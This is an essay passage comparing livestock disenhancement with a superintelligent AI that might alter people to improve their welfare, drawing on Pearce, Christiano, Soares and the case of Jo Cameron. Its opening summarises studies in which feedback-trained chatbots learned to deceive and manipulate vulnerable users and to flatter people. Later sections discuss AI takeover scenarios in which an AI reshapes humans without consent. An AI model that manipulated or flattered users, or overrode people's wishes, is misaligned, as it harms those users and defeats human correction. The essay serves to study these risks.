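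Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues then studied chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

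These models were scored on a stand-in for user satisfaction and learned, without being asked to manipulate anyone, that some users were easier to influence than to help. This is close to the second and fourth steps, though the models mostly targeted what users believed or approved of. Deeply changing what someone wants may be much harder to do by talking.

There is some evidence from real people too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants to study chatbots that flatter users by taking their side. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who judged the chatbot by user ratings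 would have counted it as a success.

Approval and engagement are crude measures of welfare, and none of these researchers set out to give a system a good one. A more careful developer might avoid the worst of these problems. But ratings and engagement data are easy to collect, and a good measure of welfare would be difficult even to define.

### Whether an AI that cared about people would respect their wishes

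Someone who cares about a friend also cares what the friend wants, and would not put electrodes in his brain to cheer him up. An AI that really cared about people might be expected to show the same restraint. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a version of this objection. He said most people would see a human's proposal to force everyone onto pleasure electrodes to make them happy as a sign of insanity, and he doubted that a truly intelligent machine would reason that way.

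An AI could know what people want without being moved by it. Farmers know that caged hens want to dust-bathe, yet they keep them in cages. Muehlhauser and Helm argue more generally that a machine's ability to achieve its goals does not make it open to moral argument. An AI could understand why people would object to the electrodes and still judge outcomes by a criterion that gives their objection no weight.

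Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI safe, had a better argument, based on what an AI would care about. In an online exchange with Soares in 2023, he pointed out that humans use more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of weaker creatures. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind, so he thought it quite plausible that an AI would use at least a trillionth of its resources in the same way. That would be enough to keep people alive and well. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

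Christiano meant care for what weaker creatures actually want, which includes not doing things to them that they would find crazy or perverse. Soares agreed that a trillionth would probably be enough if the AI used it in exactly the right way, but he doubted that even humans have this kind of care. If we met a young alien species, he guessed, we would teach them the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant their wishes. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship.

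Christiano replied that most people would ask the creatures first, and would try something else if the creatures hated the plan. He acknowledged that some utilitarians, acting without much reflection, might "help" people in a way that most of them would consider as bad as murder. Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But Christiano did make Soares slightly more inclined to think that a badly aligned AI would keep humans alive and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano said elsewhere that an AI could quite plausibly care what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with our preferences. Neither ruled out a future in which an AI keeps people alive but changes them.

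In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka suggested another way slight care could go wrong. An AI might direct its kindness toward an idealised human that it found more worth being kind to than existing people. That would give it a reason to make people more like the ideal.

The livestock debate tests Christiano's evidence because it shows what people who care about weaker creatures propose to do for them. The results are mixed, since Mellon and Gibson wanted to change how animals are farmed, but Shriver, a vegetarian, wanted to change the pigs themselves. Christiano could fairly answer that he meant creatures who can say clearly what they want, which pigs cannot.

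*Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes being nice to existing creatures from wanting the world to contain the right patterns of matter. Carlsmith recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he would not slaughter them all to escape. This is reassuring about whether a nice agent would kill, but less so about whether it would redesign others, because in the example Fridman still wants the aliens' society to be very different. A nice person with enough power over the aliens might be tempted to reform them.

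An AI's makers might therefore want to build respect for people's wishes into its goal. Muehlhauser and Helm favour ideal preference theories, which judge an outcome by what people would want if, for example, they knew more. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe an AI that pursues what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think such an AI might be possible one day but not with today's methods, and they consider it more important that an AI let people correct its mistakes.

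Even an AI that sincerely followed our wishes would have to decide which wishes to follow. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this by imagining humans who serve ants. Conitzer assumes that the ants stay roughly as they are, so he does not discuss redesign, but two of his cases are relevant to it. In one, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never modify it. This keeps the ants safe but is too rigid to help them much, since they can never live on other planets, even if they would have liked to and it required only slightly different hills. In the other, a council of humans works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, a method that lets the humans justify almost anything. The council decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

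The same problem would arise if an AI followed people's present wishes permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people come to dislike them. If the AI instead follows people's wishes as they change, it can influence those changes, and an AI that summarises people's options will influence their wishes whether or not it means to.

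*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when people's preferences change and the AI can affect those preferences. It found that every definition either led towards influence that people would not want or was too cautious. The last column of the table above is too cautious, because it would count someone who had gradually come to enjoy solitude, with no help from any machine, as still deprived of company.

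## Where the comparison between livestock and humans holds and where it fails

In 2017 Valerie Racine wrote a teaching case about a vegetarian philosophy student who wonders whether engineering animals so they cannot suffer would make factory farming more acceptable, and whether the same arguments would support altering people. Whether they would depends on how closely people resemble farm animals in the ways the arguments rely on.

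### Who can refuse

A hen can struggle when someone grabs her, but unlike a person, she can't refuse a breeding plan before anyone carries it out. She also has no opinion about what her chicks should be like, whereas most people care a great deal about what their children will be like. How much these differences protect people from well-meant alteration depends on who is altered and when.

| Change | Closest case among hens | Who can refuse | Can it leave the altered person better or worse off? |
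|---|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for the change | None | The adult | Yes |
| A benefactor alters an unwilling adult | A farmer blinds a sighted hen | The adult, who did | Yes |
| A laboratory edits an embryo | A farmer blinds embryos in their eggs | The parents | Probably |
| An AI steers who has children together | A breeder mates blind birds | The parents | No, on Palmer's argument |

Altering an unwilling adult is the easiest case to judge. Murphy and Kabasenche doubted that lack of consent explains what was wrong with lobotomy, but they were discussing patients too ill to consent. Their doubt doesn't apply to a healthy adult who understands the plan and refuses. Anyone who objects to blinding a sighted hen has a stronger reason to object to altering this person, because doing so overrides a decision as well as taking something away.

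The non-identity problem makes it harder to object on behalf of future people when the AI changes which children come into existence. But if the AI redesigned the next generation without asking, it would wrong the parents, even if the children benefited. This objection doesn't apply to hens.

Asking parents for consent protects people less with each generation. *Are we the Wolves now?* describes a hypothetical AI that begins by encouraging certain couples to have children. If most couples agree to have slightly calmer children, those children will grow up to find the next proposal less alarming than their parents would have. Eventually the AI will be asking only people it has already shaped, and nobody will have agreed to the whole change.

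### What an altered person's approval is worth

Disabled people can tell outsiders that their lives are better than outsiders suppose, and altered people could presumably do the same, but the alteration itself might be what makes them say so. The cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is the extreme case, because its breeders made it volunteer to be eaten in order to end the argument about eating meat. When Arthur Dent objects, another diner points out that the alternative is to eat an animal that would rather live.

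The diner has a point, but the cow's agreement is still no evidence that the meal is good for it. Suppose an observer thinks a change is as likely to be bad for someone as good, and that people with ordinary judgement approve of 80 per cent of the changes that are good for them and 20 per cent of those that are bad. When one of them approves, the observer should become 80 per cent confident that the change was good. If the alteration makes 95 per cent of people approve whether or not it is good for them, their approval should leave the observer at 50 per cent. If it merely makes people cheerful, and they then approve of 95 per cent of good changes and 70 per cent of bad ones, their approval should raise the observer's confidence to about 58 per cent.

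It matters whether an alteration affects how a person judges her life. Blindness doesn't make people more easily satisfied, so the testimony of blind people is good evidence of how well their lives go. A change to mood or desire could make people more easily satisfied, so their testimony would be weaker evidence.

Adams's breeders chose the cow's wish because it guaranteed agreement, and the cow would have agreed however bad being eaten was for it. People don't choose the wishes they start with either, and a woman whose parents raised her to love farming isn't deluded when she says she enjoys it. But her parents could have failed to make her love farming, and she could have told them so.

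*Are we the Wolves now?* calls the complaint that redesign would rob people of their autonomy emotionally appealing but hard to defend logically. A simpler concern is that an AI can be wrong about what is good for people, and removing their ability to object also removes the best sign of its mistake.

### Profit and benevolence

Farmers alter animals to earn more from them. Decades of innovation in the meat industry have made animals' conditions worse, according to *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Lewis Bollard, who leads the funder Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. A benefactor who alters people for their own good isn't trying to profit from them, so the comparison might seem to fail here.

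The comparison fails less than one might expect, because how a benefactor measures welfare can matter more than its motive. Suppose a farmer and a benefactor each weaken a need from 10 to 4, in conditions that meet it up to level 4. The farmer lets the conditions get worse if that pays. A benefactor that counts satisfaction keeps them the same, since each point lost would reduce satisfaction by one point and increase suffering by one. But a benefactor that counts only suffering can lower the need and the conditions together, to 3, then 2, whenever the further alteration costs less than it saves. The person would end up with almost no needs and almost nothing to meet them, much like the farmer's hen.

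Motive affects how far the alterations go. A breeding company has little reason to remove a hen's boredom unless bored hens lay fewer eggs. A benefactor redesigning humans has a reason to remove anything that lowers their welfare as the benefactor measures it, which might include envy, restlessness and grief. But a sincere benefactor would not share the farmer's incentive to mistake quiet for contentment.

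Murphy and Kabasenche object more directly to benevolent alteration. They draw on the ethics of care, which treats looking after others as central to morality, and argue that disenhancement removes an animal's needs, whereas a caring person would respond to them. This seems right about the hen that no longer wants to dust-bathe. But a doctor who cures an addict's craving also removes a need, and few people would call that uncaring. Unlike the hen or an unwilling human, the addict usually wants to lose the need.

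### Whether a superintelligence could plead lack of means

People who defend altering livestock usually argue that nothing better is going to happen, as the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University in Indiana, sums up their case.

Even farms sometimes claim too quickly that they have to change the animal rather than its surroundings. Murphy and Kabasenche describe how Temple Grandin realised that cattle panic on the way to slaughter partly because their wide-angle vision lets them see the animals ahead being killed. Someone determined to alter the animal might have tried to narrow its vision, but Grandin recommended solid walls and curved chutes, which substantially reduced the cattle's stress.

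A superintelligence that controlled most of the world's resources could hardly say that better conditions were too expensive, but it might give humans only a small share. In the earlier example, weakening a person's need cost 1 and raised the score from −2 to 4, while improving the conditions cost 6 and raised it to 10. Setting aside for now the option of producing the feeling directly, an AI that spends 6 or more per person can improve everyone's conditions. If it spends 3.5, it does best by improving conditions for half the people and weakening the need in the other half, for an average score of 7. Improving conditions for as many people as possible and leaving everyone else alone would average only 5. If it spends 1, it does best by weakening the need in everyone.

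So the amount of resources per person matters, not the share. Christiano thought that a trillionth of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to keep people alive and well. If he is right, even a grudging benefactor could provide the better conditions. If the AI spends less than that because it prefers to use the rest elsewhere, it has chosen its own lack of means, and its excuse is no better than that of a meat company that predicts its own refusal to reform. But a bad excuse doesn't make the outcome any less likely.

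Money can't prevent some human suffering, as with the two election candidates. Grief is a more common example, since money can't bring back a dead parent. Most of a caged hen's suffering can be remedied without altering the hen, for example with space, litter or a painkiller. In this respect, the case for altering people is stronger than the case for altering hens, because some human suffering may have no other remedy. But much of that suffering comes from attachments that people value, and it isn't clear how far anyone could remove grief without weakening the love behind it.

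### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Many people would accept a hornless cow, or even a hen without the urge to peck, if it were better off, but would reject the same reasoning about humans. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar view, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this formula, we should aim for the greatest total welfare of all living beings, but we may not do certain things to people even for that purpose. The second part follows Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A breeder may therefore replace sighted hens with blind ones if that raises total welfare, but nobody may rewire a person's brain for that reason.

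Anyone who applies utilitarianism to animals and Kantianism to people has to say what makes people different, and some answers would be dangerous to give to a superintelligence. If people deserve more protection because they are cleverer than hens, an AI far cleverer than people could apply utilitarianism to humans and keep Kantianism for itself. If the reason is simply that we are human, the AI can ask why our species should matter to it.

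A better answer is that people have views about how their own lives should go and can refuse what someone plans for them. They keep these abilities however intelligent the AI is, so its superiority doesn't justify ignoring them. But infants and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities lack these abilities. Philosophers call this objection the argument from marginal cases. Anyone who gives this answer must either find another reason to protect such people, which may also protect animals, or accept, as hardly anyone does, that a benefactor may treat them the way the formula allows hens to be treated.

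The resonance constraint, which holds that a being's good has to engage it, may allow a single standard for livestock and humans. On this view, a hen's good consists mostly of how her life feels, while a person's can include knowing the truth, achieving something and making their own decisions. A thought experiment of Nozick's makes the claim about people plausible. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and expected them to refuse it because they want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. A benefactor that applied this standard to both could alter the hen and leave the person alone.

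This seems the best defence of treating hens and people differently, but it protects only the wishes people have now, and a powerful benefactor could change those wishes first. It therefore also needs a rule that nobody may change a person's wishes without her agreement. A hen can't give or withhold agreement, so the rule doesn't protect her.

### David Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce applies the same standard to hens and people and concludes that we should alter both. *Paradise-Engineering and the Post-Darwinian Transition*, a short statement of his position on his website, HedWeb, predicts that genetic engineering will abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pain and misery evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes spread. Pearce wants to replace them with "gradients of bliss", so that people would still feel better or worse as things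 went well or badly, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates Pearce's proposal with numbers. If human feelings now range from −50 to +50, Pearce would move the range to between +50 and +150. The new range would be just as wide, so in principle feelings could carry as much information as they do now. This makes the proposal more attractive than engineering pigs like Wilbur, who has no unpleasant feelings, because it keeps the highs and lows that Monsó and Hintze think welfare requires. But nobody knows whether a slightly weaker bliss would make a child take her hand off a hot stove as quickly as pain does.

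Pearce's reason for changing biology rather than society also applies to the choice between altering people and improving their conditions. He argued in Treehugger that social reform and material abundance can't defeat the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to return to one's usual level of happiness after things get better or worse. In the earlier example, this means the need grows as the conditions improve. If it grows point for point, improving the conditions from 4 to 10 raises the need from 10 to 16, so the person still suffers by 6. Her satisfaction is 10 and her score is 4, the same score she would get from weakening the need at a sixth of the cost.

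If the hedonic treadmill is that strong, a superintelligence would have a good reason to alter people even if it had unlimited resources. Disabled people's reports of happiness lend Pearce some support, since they suggest that people can adapt to a great deal. But people don't get used to hunger or constant pain, so better conditions must do some lasting good. The treadmill also seems to be more of a problem for people than for hens, since a hen with a good dust bath presumably doesn't start wanting a bigger one.

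Pearce compares resistance to his proposal with past resistance to anaesthetics. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics in Philadelphia, thought labour pains were healthy and desirable, and that in 1847 *The New York Journal of Medicine* printed the view that pain was vital to surgery. These opinions should make anyone hesitate before calling suffering necessary. However, anaesthetics differ from genetic redesign because a woman in labour can refuse them, and their effects wear off.

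He could also use the point about Adams's cow against his critics. If we distrust the cow's approval because of its origin, we should be a little suspicious of our own attachment to suffering, which natural selection produced whether or not it was good for us. That is a fair reason to doubt that people always know what would make them happy, but it doesn't justify overriding them, because a person's refusal is also her decision about her own life.

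### Jo Cameron

Pearce's supporters can point to a real person. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman in Scotland, later named as Jo Cameron, who at 66 had a thumb operation that is normally very painful. She rated her pain afterwards as 0 out of 10 and took only paracetamol. Hot chillies gave her mouth a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

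She lacks a stretch of DNA close to the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the body makes. She also carries a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of the four people the researchers compared her with.

Cameron worked as a special education teacher. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was known for her patience with very difficult pupils, and she goes to protests and cries at sad films. Her life is good evidence that people don't need much suffering to be kind or to care about politics. Her protests also show that a person can disapprove of something without feeling much distress about it, which is relevant to the worry that altered people couldn't object.

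Her testimony is better evidence than the cow's, since nobody designed her to approve of anything. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, which quotes *A world without pain*, Ariel Levy's profile of her in *The New Yorker*, reports that she didn't realise she was unusual until she was 65. She had assumed that other people hurt themselves more. She says in the profile that she has seen pain and stress, but that they are an abstract thing to her. However, her mutation may also have made her cheerful, and cheerful people tend to approve of the lives they have. She went back to work the day after her first husband's funeral. She says, in effect, that this wasn't coldness, because you help people as much as you can and then help someone else. People who think grief is part of loving someone may not be satisfied with that explanation.

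Astral Codex Ten overstates the case when it calls Cameron "totally fine and normal". Habib and colleagues report that she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, that her thumb was badly deformed and her hip severely worn before anyone treated them, and that she had long-standing memory lapses. She also lived among people who feel pain, including doctors who could tell her that a joint needed replacing. Nobody knows how a society made up entirely of people like her would manage.

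Cameron's case may not show what the mutation does. A Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found a few other people who seemed to have the same combination of variants. None had unusual resistance to pain. Cameron's son, who had the deletion without the common variant, felt somewhat less pain than usual, but Habib and colleagues studied only one family, so chance or another gene could explain part of her condition.

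Above all, Cameron has had a fairly good life in fairly good conditions. Her case supports Pearce because it is evidence that a person might do well with less capacity to suffer. But a benefactor that altered people instead of improving bad conditions would need evidence about how people like her fare when they are poor, confined or mistreated.

### Change that people choose

People treat suffering by changing how they feel. They take painkillers and antidepressants, and Pearce relieved his own severe depression with the drug selegiline. Murphy and Kabasenche are therefore only partly right that when humans suffer, we look for the harmful conditions and change them instead of discarding our capacity to feel. People accept a great deal of alteration when the person being altered has asked for it.

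Pearce says his project requires only that we not be committed to perpetuating *involuntary* suffering, so an adult who wanted to keep her capacity for grief could do so. The benefactor described earlier would have no reason to give her that choice. Pearce's argument for abolishing suffering therefore doesn't justify what the benefactor would do, though it would come very close without the word "involuntary".

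What people choose also depends on their alternatives. Thompson's assembly-line workers might gladly take the aspirin if nobody was going to improve the factory, but this would show only that they preferred relief to pain, not that they preferred it to a better factory. An AI that withheld better conditions and then offered to make people mind their conditions less could get sincere agreement from nearly everyone.

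The Far Out Initiative's recent history shows how hard it may be to leave the decision to the person. Michael Sparks founded this small project in 2023, in conversation with Pearce, to reproduce Cameron's condition. According to Astral Codex Ten, its leaders planned to begin with livestock, because the law allows this kind of editing in animals but not in humans, and then return to people. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (2026) announced that the group had dropped the plan. A Pfizer drug that blocks FAAH had raised people's anandamide about tenfold without usefully relieving arthritis pain. The group also concluded that it had been wrong to expect an adult to acquire Cameron's condition, because the mutation had affected her brain throughout its development. It also feared that dulling people's emotions with drugs would sedate them rather than free them.

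If the group is right about development, a change like Cameron's can be made only in embryos, which can't agree to it. By the time people are old enough to choose it, it would be too late. This objection doesn't apply to livestock in the same way, since breeders would edit them as embryos anyway.

Parents already pass on a capacity for suffering without asking their children, so Pearce could fairly say that doing nothing also imposes a choice. A reversible change, like the switch Esvelt proposed for laboratory mice, would help. Parents would still decide how a child started out, but the child could reverse the decision as an adult if she controlled the switch. The Far Out Initiative now favours a different approach, which uses ultrasound to act on particular circuits in adult brains. It promises not to coerce anyone and wants to preserve people's responses to real danger. The method is at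 an early stage, but a person could try it and then decide whether to continue.
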